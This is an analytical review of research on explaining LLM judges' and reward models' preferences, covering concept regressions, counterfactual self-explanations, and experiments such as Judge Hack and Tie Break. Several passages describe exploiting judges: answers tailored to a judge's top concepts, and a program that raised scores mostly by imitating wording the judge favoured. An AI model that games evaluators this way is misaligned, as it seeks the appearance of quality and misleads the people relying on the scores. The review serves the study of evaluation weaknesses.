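### Models that explain their own decisions

An LLM judge explains its own decision, and no written rule specifies exactly where that decision would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find that point. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, made predictions such as whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, then each described a change to the facts that would reverse its prediction. The researchers had each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they could check each proposed change and find the smallest one that worked.

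The models' proposals usually worked but changed much more than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 in 46% of cases described the largest house the data allowed. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the proposed changes were usually too small. For predictions of income, the average share of proposals that worked dropped from 97% to 36%. A writer who followed such advice from a judge might rewrite a whole answer unnecessarily or make a correction too small to change the judge's decision.

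Larger models seem better at editing a text to reverse their own classification of it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on this task in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, and each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Having a model name its reasons before editing made its explanations more plausible, since the edits came closer to the words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, since the edits reversed its classification less often.

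Some evidence also supports self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted how a second model would answer a changed version of a question. Its predictions were more accurate after it read the second model's explanation of its original answer. Explanations from other models that had given the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. An explanation can therefore contain information about a model's criteria without naming all of them.

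*Necessary or Sufficient?* tested a task closer to ordinary judging. Eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and named the three features that had most influenced their rating. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, which the researchers removed one at a time. In 26% of responses, removing a passage the model had not cited changed the score more often than removing the least influential passage it had cited. The models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a chatbot's safety rules) most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores.

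Arunkumar points out that removing one passage at a time can miss a passage's influence. If a prompt contains two passages that would each earn a 5 on their own, removing either leaves the score at 5, so both seem to have no influence. The housing family's assets and home would look equally irrelevant by this method.

Many judges weigh criteria against one another, so fixing one fault can be enough to change the decision. *iRULER* (2026), a tool that gives writers feedback, computes a score out of 100 from weighted criteria. In its example, a text scores 56 overall and 2 out of 5 for creativity, which has a weight of 20%. Raising creativity to 3 adds 20/5 = 4 points, whatever the text's other weaknesses.

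But an explanation can be unfaithful even if acting on it changes the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for explanations that people can act on, and the invented judge shows how this differs from faithfulness. The judge picked answer 1 for its confident tone but called it more accurate. If the author of answer 2 believes this and raises that answer's accuracy score from 7 to 8, its overall score rises from 6.4 to 7.1, above answer 1's 6.9.

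Revising an answer to address a stated criterion may not change a real judge's verdict. Bagaria and colleagues also changed the answers instead of the criteria, with one answer written to satisfy a medical criterion and another to violate it. Their small judge correctly distinguished the two in only 38% of 493 pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% and reversed them in 18%. For this judge, the rubric was a poor guide to what would change the verdict. An alternative is to revise answers using concepts that researchers have extracted from the judge's past choices, ignoring the stated criteria.

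## Working out a judge's concepts from its choices

In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) developed an automated method for inferring a judge's criteria from its choices instead of its rationales. They had another language model describe how the answers being compared differed, then fitted a formula that uses those differences to predict which answer a judge will pick.

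They explained twelve sets of preferences this way. Nine came from LLM judges: six from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning; two from Gemini 1.5 Flash, with and without worked examples in the prompt; and one from Llama 3.1. Two more came from the reward models QRM 8B and Skywork 8B, and one came from people. All the models date from 2024.

### From pairs of answers to concept labels

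The data cover eight domains with 800 pairs of answers each, half for finding concepts and half for fitting and testing the formulas. Five domains come from Reddit (general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations) and one from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The other two are PKU, a dataset about safety, and UltraFeedback, a general one. In the forum pairs, the preferred answer had at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The two answers had similar lengths, and the preferred one appeared later in the thread, so extra time to collect votes cannot explain its lead.

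The method has four stages:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads five examples at a time, with the preferred answers marked, and proposes ten concepts that could explain the preferences. In half of the batches, the prompt rules out ten obvious concepts, such as helpfulness and clarity, to get more specific ones.
2. A program flags concepts whose names share a word stem, and a language model decides whether they mean the same thing. This left 624 concepts. Of these, 75 had turned up in at least four domains. The others were more specialised, such as "version awareness" for software.
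3. Gemini 1.5 Pro picks the concepts that are relevant to a question and compares the two answers on each.
4. A regression learns how much weight each concept has in a judge's choices.

The third stage turns each pair into a vector *x*, a list with one number per concept. In the simpler version, the number is 1 if the first answer fits the concept better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal or the concept is irrelevant. If the first answer is more accurate, the second is clearer and they are equally polite, the vector for these three concepts is (1, −1, 0). Gemini makes each comparison in both orders, and the number is 0 if the results contradict each other. In the other version, Gemini scores each answer from 1 to 7 on each concept, and the vector contains the differences between the two answers' scores.

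The first three stages don't depend on the judge being explained, so the researchers ran them once and refitted only the regression for each judge. The whole project cost about $2,000.

Six students checked Gemini's comparisons by labelling 40 pairs on ten concepts each, without seeing its labels. The researchers evaluated the results with a procedure from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the rest. Suppose that, out of 100 labels, the model agrees better on 25, the annotator agrees better on 15, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 85% and the annotator's is 75%. The model beats an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which was 10 percentage points in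 this study. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Gemini passed, with an average share of 85%, so it can stand in for one of the students. But the students often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was only 0.27 on average between two students, and 0.33 between Gemini and the students' majority. The labels used in the regression are therefore noisy.

### The regression

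The weights for a domain *d* are the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that domain:

β(d) = b + s(d)

The model multiplies each concept's value by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function:

P(first answer wins) = σ(β(d) · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose accuracy has a shared weight of 0.10 and an extra 0.05 for legal questions, while clarity has a weight of 0.05 for all questions. If the first answer to a legal question leads by two points on accuracy and trails by one on clarity, the total is 2 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the predicted probability that it wins is σ(0.25) ≈ 56%.

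Training minimises both the prediction error from each domain's full weights and the error from the shared weights alone, called the shared loss. Without the shared loss, the shared weights could be useless on their own, as long as the domain-specific weights corrected them. The researchers tested this by leaving one domain out of the training data and using the shared weights to predict choices in it. The formula for GPT-4o was right 79.1% of the time with the shared loss and 76.5% without it.

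Two further terms penalise the size of the weights, one for the shared weights and one for the domain-specific weights. They push the weight of a concept that adds little to exactly zero, so the explanation contains a few dozen concepts instead of hundreds. Raising the penalty on one set of weights shifts weight to the other set.

### What a weight means

Calderon and his co-workers report a concept's importance as its lift, the relative increase in the probability that an answer wins when its value on the concept rises by one unit. The formula follows from the slope of the logistic curve, which is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)). When the answers are evenly matched, σ(z) is 1/2 and the slope is 1/4. For a concept with weight *w*:

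increase in probability ≈ w / 4

lift ≈ (w / 4) / (1/2) = w / 2, or 50 × w per cent

A weight of 0.1 raises the probability from 50% to 52.5%. That is an increase of 2.5 percentage points but a lift of 5%, because 2.5 is 5% of 50.

The lift differs when the two answers are not evenly matched. At a starting probability *p*, it is about (1 − p) × w, so a weight of 0.1 gives a lift of 2% for an answer with an 80% chance and 8% for one with a 20% chance. The average is still 5% because the training data include every pair in both orders, so for every 80% chance there is also a 20% chance.

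Every weight in the study was below 0.25, so the lift from a single concept is at most about 12.5%. A clear prediction needs a lead of several points on one concept or a lead on several concepts.

### How well the formulas matched the choices

The table shows the fidelity of the formulas on pairs they had not been fitted to, using the simpler version of the vectors.

| Source of preferences | Fidelity, all domains | Lowest domain | Highest domain |
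|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 64.8% (law) | 90.2% (UltraFeedback) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.8% | 65.0% (law) | 89.0% (UltraFeedback) |
| Llama 3.1 | 81.6% | 73.9% (law) | 88.4% (UltraFeedback) |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 63.2% (law) | 86.7% (UltraFeedback) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.6% | 63.6% (law) | 84.8% (UltraFeedback) |
| Skywork 8B | 69.7% | 64.2% (PKU) | 73.8% (law) |
| QRM 8B | 69.6% | 62.3% (PKU) | 75.4% (UltraFeedback) |
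| People | 65.5% | 61.0% (PKU) | 71.6% (UltraFeedback) |

About a fifth of GPT-4o's choices remain unexplained, as do more than a third of its choices on legal questions. The 65.5% for people is close to the best result of any system in the study. An ensemble of eight Gemini 1.5 Flash judges, each given ten worked examples, predicted 66.0% of people's preferences.

The figures for the judges leave out all ties, meaning pairs on which a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. A tie shows that the order decided the verdict, so the researchers removed precisely the cases in which a known bias had the most influence. Removing them also makes the task easier, because judges tend to tie on close calls. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash fit this explanation:

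| Prompt for Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ties | Fidelity on the other pairs | Share of all pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ten worked examples | 10.7% | 78.2% | about 70% |
| Plain | 21.3% | 82.8% | about 65% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.1% | 84.4% | about 57% |

The last column is fidelity multiplied by the share of pairs without a tie. The formula accounts for a smaller share of the step-by-step judge's verdicts than of any other judge's, even though its fidelity is highest for that judge.

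Fidelity might also be high simply because language models tend to agree about answers. The researchers tested this by using each judge's choices to predict every other judge's. Their formula predicted GPT-4o's choices better than any model from another family did, and they conclude that it captures habits particular to each judge. But GPT-4o-mini, which is from the same family, predicted GPT-4o's choices about as well as the formula did (79.7% against 80.0%).

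This comparison also appears to count a judge's ties as errors, which favors the formula because it never ties. QRM matched 73% of GPT-4o's choices, but GPT-4o matched only 58% of QRM's. That gap would be expected if GPT-4o tied on about a fifth of the pairs and got no credit for them, since 0.8 × 73% = 58%. If ties earned half credit, as elsewhere in the paper, some models from other families might predict GPT-4o's choices as well as the formula does.

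### What judges and people rewarded

For this comparison, the researchers used the version with scores from 1 to 7, because it shows finer differences. These are the five shared concepts with the largest weights in four of the explanations:

| People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | QRM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of knowledge | Helpfulness | Depth of knowledge | Neutrality |
| Confidence | Usefulness | Usefulness | Focus |
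| Expertise | Expertise | Helpfulness | Relevance |
| Clarity | Depth of knowledge | Expertise | Professionalism |
| Authority | Informativeness | Specificity | Solution orientation |

People and both judges reward apparent expertise. People also give a lot of weight to clarity, authority and confidence. Factuality and accuracy are ninth and tenth on GPT-4o's list but have no weight in the explanation of people's choices. The researchers suggest that forum users without specialist knowledge favour answers that sound expert because they can't verify the content, and that language models are better at checking it.

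The instructions might also contribute to the difference, since the judges had a prompt to choose the answer with "more accurate and relevant information" and forum users did not. But the prompt alone can't account for GPT-4o's result, because all nine judges received this instruction and neither accuracy nor factuality is in the top ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1.

People may still care about accuracy when its estimated weight is zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro labels which answer is more accurate, and it may be wrong about a legal question or a recipe. Random errors in a concept's labels reduce its estimated weight, and the penalties can then push a small weight to zero. Upvotes are also a rough measure of what people value, and the supposedly human preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

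Even the most heavily weighted concepts can reveal little about a judge's criteria. Any judge that does its job will prefer the more helpful answer, so saying that GPT-4o rewards helpfulness is close to saying that it picks the answer Gemini considers better. Positive framing is more informative, because it ranks seventh on GPT-4o's list although the prompt never mentions it. Neutrality, which tops the list for both reward models, is also more informative.

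A second experiment provides some evidence that the differences between judges and people are real. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had judged two answers a tie, the researchers asked it which one better fitted four given concepts. They then measured how much this improved its agreement with people, compared with leaving the ties unresolved. The gain was 1.8 percentage points with random concepts, 2.2 with those Gemini weights most, 2.9 with those people weight most, and 5.2 with those people weight most heavily relative to Gemini. Across two models and five sets of ties, the last group of concepts did best in nine of ten comparisons. The gains are small and the comparisons overlap, but the weights evidently contain some information about which concepts the judge underweights.

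### What fidelity does not prove

The weights can only cover concepts that Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed, and its prompt made it more likely to propose ones that sound like legitimate criteria. Each definition had to begin with "A good response" or "A bad response", so the list was unlikely to include features such as coming first in the prompt or containing empty padding. The published abstract calls the concepts "rubrics". A formula made only of such concepts will look like a sensible marking scheme even if the judge's actual criteria are not sensible.

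Gemini proposed the concepts from pairs labelled with people's preferences, not the judges' choices. When a trial used Gemini 1.5 Flash's preferences instead, Gemini proposed mostly the same concepts, perhaps because its proposals depend mainly on the content of the answers and little on which one was preferred. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn recurring features from data, to find concepts, and Gajcin and colleagues extract rules from a judge's decisions.

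A more serious problem is that the concepts overlap, which makes their weights hard to separate, as with the criterion scores that Feuer and colleagues studied. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe the same difficulty for human choices, because options usually differ in many ways at once. Suppose that whenever one answer leads by a point on accuracy, it also leads by a point on depth of knowledge. These three formulas then make identical predictions:

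| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on depth of knowledge | Lift from one more point on depth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Formula 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Formula 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% |

All three formulas have the same fidelity, but they predict different results when a writer makes an answer sound more knowledgeable without making it more accurate. The writer gains nothing under formula 1 but can easily exploit the judge under formula 3. More pairs of the same kind, however many, would not show which formula is right.

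Real concepts don't overlap this completely, but the study's list contains many near-synonyms. Its check for duplicates compares only concepts whose names share a word stem, so it would miss pairs like helpfulness and usefulness, or accuracy and factuality. All four are among GPT-4o's top ten. If the judge has one criterion where the list has two, the regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

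In the study's own comparisons, formulas with shared weights and formulas with separate weights for each domain matched GPT-4o's choices about equally well. Using only shared weights matched 79.5% of the choices, using only separate weights matched 79.3%, and combining them matched 80.0%. The paper presents the prominence of domain-specific concepts as one of its main findings, and they may well matter, but removing them lowers the match for this judge by only half a percentage point. The drop is larger for people's preferences, from 65.5% to 62.3%.

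The explanation also changes with the strength of the penalties. For GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, the number of shared concepts with a nonzero weight ranged from 53 to 17. Calderon and colleagues report that the leading concepts stay roughly the same, so the top of each list is more trustworthy than the rest.

The formula also assumes that the effects of concepts add up, without the terms for combinations that Feuer and colleagues included in their polynomial version. Calderon and colleagues chose a linear model because people find it easier to understand. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which fits similar regressions to the preferences of people and LLM judges, tested whether the effect of varied citations depends on an answer's length. It found a significant interaction in only one of ten models. Addition may therefore be adequate for some features, but this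 test covered only one interaction, between two features that are easy to measure.

Both papers warn that their results are correlations. Calderon and his colleagues say that their method is not causal, and that an explanation must be causal to be faithful. They add that logistic regression can approximate causal effects if it includes the relevant confounders, which are other features that affect both a concept and the verdict. Nobody can be sure that it includes them when one language model proposed and labelled the list of concepts.

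Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to go beyond correlation in a follow-up, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. They have a model rewrite texts to change one concept, and they keep a rewrite only if at most one or two other concepts also change. An algorithm then uses the expanded data to infer which concepts affect the model's decision directly and which affect it only through other concepts. The rewrites break up some of the combinations of concepts that make weights interchangeable. But the same model finds the concepts, labels the texts and rewrites them, so its mistakes can carry over from one step to the next.

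The researchers applied this method to Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 14B as judges of Reddit answers. The concepts with a direct effect predicted 79%, 83% and 64% of their choices, compared with averages of 74%, 78% and 62% for other sets of concepts. The improvement is modest, and the comparison is still a test of prediction.

They also built a separate graph for each question, because they think a judge's criteria for a question about nutrition have little to do with its criteria for one about programming. If they are right, the single set of weights that Feuer and colleagues used for all questions may have averaged over different criteria, and even one set per domain may do the same.

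To test the weights more directly, Calderon and his co-workers had language models write new answers around each judge's top concepts, then checked whether the judge's choices changed accordingly.

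## Writing answers to fit the judge's top concepts

Calderon and colleagues built a test called Judge Hack to check whether GPT-4o rewards expertise and usefulness themselves. If it does, answers written to show those qualities should beat answers written to show other ones. If the two concepts have large weights in the formula only because they tend to accompany something else that GPT-4o rewards, answers written to show them may gain nothing.

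### The experiment

The researchers took 50 new questions from each of their eight domains, 400 in all, and had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, write three kinds of answer:

- a plain answer, from a prompt that only asked for a response to the question;
- a tailored answer, from the same prompt plus the definitions of the four concepts with the largest weights for a given judge in that domain;
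- a control answer, from the same prompt plus the definitions of four random domain-specific concepts.

The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the reward model QRM 8B. Each compared every tailored answer and every control answer with a plain answer to the same question, for a total of 4,800 comparisons (3 judges × 2 writers × 2 sets of concepts × 400 questions). Both answers in a pair presumably came from the same writer, so a judge's preference for one model's style cannot explain a win.

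These are the top four concepts in two of the domains:

| Judge | Food | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | usefulness, expertise, informativeness, solution orientation | helpfulness, value addition, informativeness, positive framing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | usefulness, interpretation, focus, completeness | relevance, helpfulness, informativeness, problem recognition |
| QRM 8B | solution orientation, helpfulness, focus, neutrality | focus, domain specificity, neutrality, topicality |

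The published lists come from the version of the formula that uses scores from 1 to 7, while Judge Hack used the simpler version, so the writers may have seen slightly different concepts. Most of the concepts are ordinary virtues, such as being useful and informative, and a model that aims for those is hardly tricking the judge.

### The results

Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred GPT-4o-mini's tailored answer in 76.2% of comparisons and tied on another 19.3%. With half a win for each tie, the win rate is:

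76.2 + 19.3 / 2 ≈ 85.9%

QRM hardly ever ties, because it scores each answer separately and their order cannot change its choice.

| Judge | Writer | Concepts | Win | Tie | Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | top four | 76.2% | 19.3% | 4.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | random | 51.5% | 27.3% | 21.2% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | top four | 46.9% | 33.0% | 20.2% | 63.4% |
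| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | random | 27.7% | 32.8% | 39.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | top four | 38.8% | 59.8% | 1.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | random | 27.0% | 63.2% | 9.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | top four | 20.1% | 74.6% | 5.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | random | 13.9% | 63.7% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM 8B | GPT-4o-mini | top four | 54.7% | 0.7% | 44.5% | 55.1% |
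| QRM 8B | GPT-4o-mini | random | 43.5% | 1.3% | 55.2% | 44.1% |
| QRM 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | top four | 49.7% | 0.8% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| QRM 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | random | 35.8% | 0.5% | 63.7% | 36.0% |

Answers written to fit the judge's top concepts did better than answers written to fit random ones in all six pairings of judge and writer, by 10 to 21 percentage points. With 400 comparisons per row, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 7 points at most, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the six.

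Tailored answers consistently beat plain ones with the two LLM judges but not with QRM, so the paper's claim that they consistently win is only partly right. QRM picked Gemini 1.5 Flash's tailored answers no more often than expected by chance. It picked GPT-4o-mini's 55.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of a preference. Chance alone would produce a result that far from 50% about 4% of the time, and the paper's threshold for significance is 0.6%.

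### Two baselines for two questions

Both LLM judges rated GPT-4o-mini's answers higher even when the concepts were random. Perhaps any list of things to consider makes this model write longer or more careful answers, though the paper does not report answer lengths. Without the random-concept control, we would credit the explanation of Gemini 1.5 Pro with all 36 points by which the tailored answers exceeded an even split. Random concepts account for 15 of those points, which leaves 21 for the choice of concepts.

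Random concepts had the opposite effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose control answers lost to its plain answers with all three judges. Many of the specialised concepts probably did not suit the question. For example, a model that tries to work the food concept "recipe modification" into an answer about storing bread will waste space. When the researchers labelled answers for the regression, they first had a model pick the concepts relevant to each question, but they describe no such step for Judge Hack. It is unclear why GPT-4o-mini did better with random concepts. It may have left out concepts that did not fit, or its plain answers may have had more room for improvement.

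When random concepts make answers worse, the gap between tailored and control answers overstates what a writer gains by knowing the judge's concepts. With GPT-4o as judge and Gemini 1.5 Flash as writer, tailored answers won 6.2 points more often than control answers and lost 17.1 points less often, so most of the gap comes from control answers losing to plain ones. A writer who wants a higher score would otherwise write a plain answer, not one using random concepts. Against plain answers, tailoring raised the win rate from an even 50% to 57.4%, a gain of 7.4 points, while the gap to the control is 11.6 points.

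The difference is clearest for QRM. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the answers, those tailored to QRM's top concepts did 14 points better than those tailored to random concepts, which supports the explanation, but no better than plain answers. This makes sense if Gemini's plain answers are already focused and neutral, since asking for more of both would change little.

The control may also be too easy to beat. Calderon and his co-workers use "domain-specific" for concepts outside the 75 found in at least half of the domains. If the term means the same here, the random sets could not include helpfulness, usefulness or expertise, and the test partly compares general virtues with specialised ones. Answers written to fit a different judge's top concepts would be a harder control. GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's lists for travel both contain helpfulness and informativeness, so GPT-4o might favour the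 answers written for Gemini 1.5 Pro as much as those written for itself. If so, the formulas would describe what language models favour in general rather than what sets one judge apart. The researchers could check this with the answers they already have.

### GPT-4o's ties

Ties largely explain why GPT-4o seems less responsive to tailoring than Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o tied on 60% to 75% of the comparisons, and each tie counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge ties on 59.8% of pairs and prefers the tailored answer in all the others, the win rate is 40.2 + 59.8 / 2 = 70.1%. With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's tailored answers had a win rate of 68.7%, close to that maximum.

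Leaving out the ties gives a different picture. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini's tailored answers, the share of wins is 38.8 / (38.8 + 1.5) = 96%. The same calculation for the other rows gives:

| Judge | Writer | Wins without ties, top four | Wins without ties, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 73% |
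| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | 38% |

When GPT-4o had a stable preference, it favoured tailored answers at least as strongly as Gemini 1.5 Pro did. These percentages are less comparable than the win rates because the remaining pairs differ from row to row and are probably those whose answers differed most.

The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so GPT-4o could not call two answers equal. Its ties are cases where the order of the answers, or random variation, decided the verdict. A developer who ran each comparison once would have counted them as ordinary wins and losses. Judges from 2026 react much less to order, so one of them might tie less often in the same test and show a larger effect of tailoring, but nobody seems to have repeated Judge Hack with newer judges.

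### Settling ties with people's concepts

In the companion test, Tie Break, a model settles a judge's ties by picking the answer that better fits four given concepts. Before choosing those concepts, the researchers refitted the formulas without the ties they wanted to settle.

An unsettled tie counts as half right, so the starting point is 50% agreement with people, and a gain of 5 points means 55%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each settled the same five sets of ties, three from differently prompted versions of the former and two from the latter. Averaging the ten results for each kind of prompt gives:

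| Concepts in the prompt | Average gain (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary judging prompt) | 3.1 | 0.0 to 6.2 |
| Four random concepts | 3.2 | 1.7 to 5.2 |
| Those the model itself weights most | 4.1 | 2.1 to 7.3 |
| Those people weight most | 5.0 | 2.9 to 6.3 |
| Those people weight most relative to the model | 6.7 | 4.0 to 10.8 |

Random concepts did no better than the ordinary prompt, which suggests that the gains come from the choice of concepts rather than from having a list. The paper ranks the four kinds of concepts in the order the table lists them. The averages support this ranking, but the full order holds in only six of the ten cases.

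When one model settled the other's ties with the ordinary prompt, agreement with people rose by 4.1 points on average. Adding the concepts that people weight most relative to the model raised the gain to 7.8 points. A developer with access to two models could therefore get about half of the gain without using the concepts.

The effect on a judge's overall accuracy is small because only some pairs are ties. The largest gain on ties is 10.8 points, for the judge with ten worked examples, but ties make up only 10.7% of its pairs, so the overall gain is about 1.2 points (0.107 × 10.8). The largest overall gain is about 2.5 points, for the step-by-step judge, which tied on almost a third of its pairs.

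Tie Break has an advantage over Judge Hack because people's choices measure success independently of the judge. But this measure mostly tests the formula for people and the differences between people and judges. The row that tests a judge's own concepts is only 0.9 points above the random row.

### Whether people would prefer the tailored answers

No person rated the tailored answers in Judge Hack, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 85.9% might reflect answers that were more useful and complete, answers that only looked that way to the judge, or some of each. For example, someone who knows that a judge rewards expertise can show it by explaining a subject better or just by using technical words. The small advantage of the judges' own concepts in Tie Break hints that those concepts are related to what people want, but the answers in that test came from existing datasets and weren't tailored to the judge's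 concepts.

Unlike Judge Hack, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes human ratings. The researchers rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) or vagueness. To add jargon, for example, they turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways, they rewrote each answer a second time to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers tested three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models.

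The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. If a judge picks the sycophantic answer in 80 of 100 pairs and the human majority picks it in 50, they must disagree on at least 30 pairs. Models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models conflicted with people on only about 15% of the pairs.

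A judge may pick one kind of answer more than 80% of the time because people like it too or because the judge has a quirk that people don't share. Either could explain the 85.9% in Judge Hack. Comparing that figure with how often people choose tailored answers would not be enough to tell, since the judge and people might prefer them equally often but in different pairs. Similarly, the reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did but disagreed with people on a substantial share of pairs.

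Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time across all five features. That figure is weak evidence of how people would rate answers tailored to usefulness or completeness, because the researchers picked features they already suspected of misleading judges rather than extracting them from a judge's choices.

One of their results raises a doubt about the extracted concepts. Specificity is among the five shared concepts with the most weight for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also for GPT-4o when it reasons step by step. Yet the three LLM judges, including GPT-4o, preferred vague answers much more often than people did. The two findings can be reconciled, since the vague answers touched on more points, which may have earned them credit for comprehensiveness, and the questions all concerned language technology. But a large weight for specificity evidently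 does not guarantee that a judge will reject a vague answer.

A judge's scores alone are not enough to show whether tailoring answers to the judge improves them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that revised an AI system to score better with a judge raised the system's scores from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by imitating wording the judge was sensitive to.

 The program found this weakness without any explanation of the judge, and nothing in the scores distinguished the result from a real improvement.

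### Adding one behaviour and taking it away

Judge Hack adds four concepts at once and never removes any. A writer who tries to show more depth of knowledge may also include more correct facts, so a win could mean that the judge rewards depth, accuracy or both. The paper reports no check that the tailored answers showed more of the four concepts, although the researchers' labelling method could have measured this.

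*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to three reward models. A language model reads two answers with different scores and names specific behaviours that might explain the difference. The researchers then add one of these behaviours to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. If rewriting tends to raise scores whatever the change, adding a behaviour will seem to work, but removing it will not lower the score.

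GPT-4o's explanations passed the adding half of the test 46% to 50% of the time, the removing half 44% to 47%, and both halves 35% to 38%. If the two results were unrelated, the explanations would have passed both halves about 20% to 23% of the time, so the behaviours tended to work in both directions or in neither. Models that He and colleagues trained on the outcomes of such tests did better, passing both halves 38% to 48% of the time.

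GPT-4o's explanations scored much higher, 75% to 79%, on the paper's measure of how well they predict the reward model's preference. So explanations that predict well can still name behaviours that do not affect the score, and the same may be true of Calderon and colleagues' formulas. The pass rates do not apply to those formulas, because they come from explanations of single pairs and from reward models rather than prompted judges.

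Neither direction of this test measures quality. Removing correct facts from an answer should lower its score, so a judge that lowers it is working correctly. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* leaves to future work the related question of when a judge's preferences make it suitable for a particular task.

### The judge's stated criteria as a rival set

Judge Hack compares a judge's extracted concepts with random ones, but not with the criteria the judge states. The two LLM judges in the test replied with only a letter, so they gave no reasons that a writer could have followed. Their prompt did state some criteria, including accuracy and relevance. Accuracy ranks tenth among GPT-4o's shared concepts and relevance is not in the top ten, so answers written to the prompt's criteria would differ from answers written to the top four concepts. The researchers could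 also have taken criteria from the step-by-step versions of the same judges, which wrote a short explanation before each verdict.

If answers written to the judge's stated criteria won as often as those tailored to its top concepts, the formula would give a writer no advantage over believing the judge. If they won less often, that would suggest the extracted concepts are a better guide to what the judge rewards, but the gap could also arise because some criteria are easier to meet on request than others. GPT-4o-mini can frame an answer more positively when prompted, but it cannot state facts it does not know. Answers written for accuracy might therefore win less often because they were no more accurate, even if the judge gives accuracy a great deal of weight. To rule this out, the researchers would have to measure how much each set of instructions changed the answers, for instance by having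 people check the facts, and compare the judge's reactions to equal changes.

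## Two other explanations built from judges' behaviour

Calderon and colleagues could only weight concepts that Gemini had proposed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, by James Wedgwood, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith, first uses an algorithm to find recurring differences between answers, then has a language model name them. This can reveal preferences that nobody thought to list. Gajcin and colleagues explain guardrails with plain-language rules instead of weights. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read, but the readable features predict the judges' choices poorly, and the rules can stop matching a judge when someone alters the text.

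### From answers to named features

Wedgwood and colleagues combined pairs of answers from three collections of human preferences: Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would decide most of those choices, and kept only the first exchange of each conversation. This left 27,734 pairs. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash judged which answer in each pair was better.

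Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, had developed the method to explain people's preferences. It has four steps:

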